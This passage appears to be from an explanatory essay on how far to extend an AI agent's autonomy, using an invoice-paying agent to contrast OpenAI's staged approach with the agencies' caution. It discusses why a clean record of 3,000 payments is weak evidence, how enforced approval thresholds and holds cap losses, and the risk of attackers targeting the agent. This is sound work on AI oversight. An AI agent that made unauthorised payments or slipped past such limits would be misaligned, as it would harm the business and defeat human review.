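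Like OpenAI, the agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. The two disagree about how far the stages should go and whether evidence from easy tasks can justify giving an agent harder ones. Each side's interests also favour its position. OpenAI sells agents, so it gains when customers give them more to do. The agencies protect government systems and critical infrastructure, and they do not bear the cost when a manufacturer keeps processing invoices by hand.

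An agent's good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the invoice agent has made 3,000 payments and none was unauthorised. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of unauthorised payments could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about two in a five-day week at 400 payments a day. This calculation also assumes that future payments will resemble past ones. Attackers have more reason to target the agent when it can pay larger sums, and a new model makes much of the old record irrelevant.

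OpenAI's argument is stronger than this because it requires evidence about the limits as well as the agent's behaviour. A payment system that rejects every test payment above its threshold will also reject such payments when the agent is wrong. The manufacturer could therefore raise the approval threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 with some confidence, since the $50,000 hold would still cap the total loss between reviews. But raising the hold to $200,000 would move the worst outcome from 3 to 4 on GovTech's impact scale, however many small payments the agent had made correctly.

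Where no enforced limit exists, it is better to follow the agencies' cautious approach. The manufacturer can let the agent pay invoices for chairs when they match an order and a delivery record. It can send consulting invoices to the manager who hired the consultant, even if the agent has never paid a false one.
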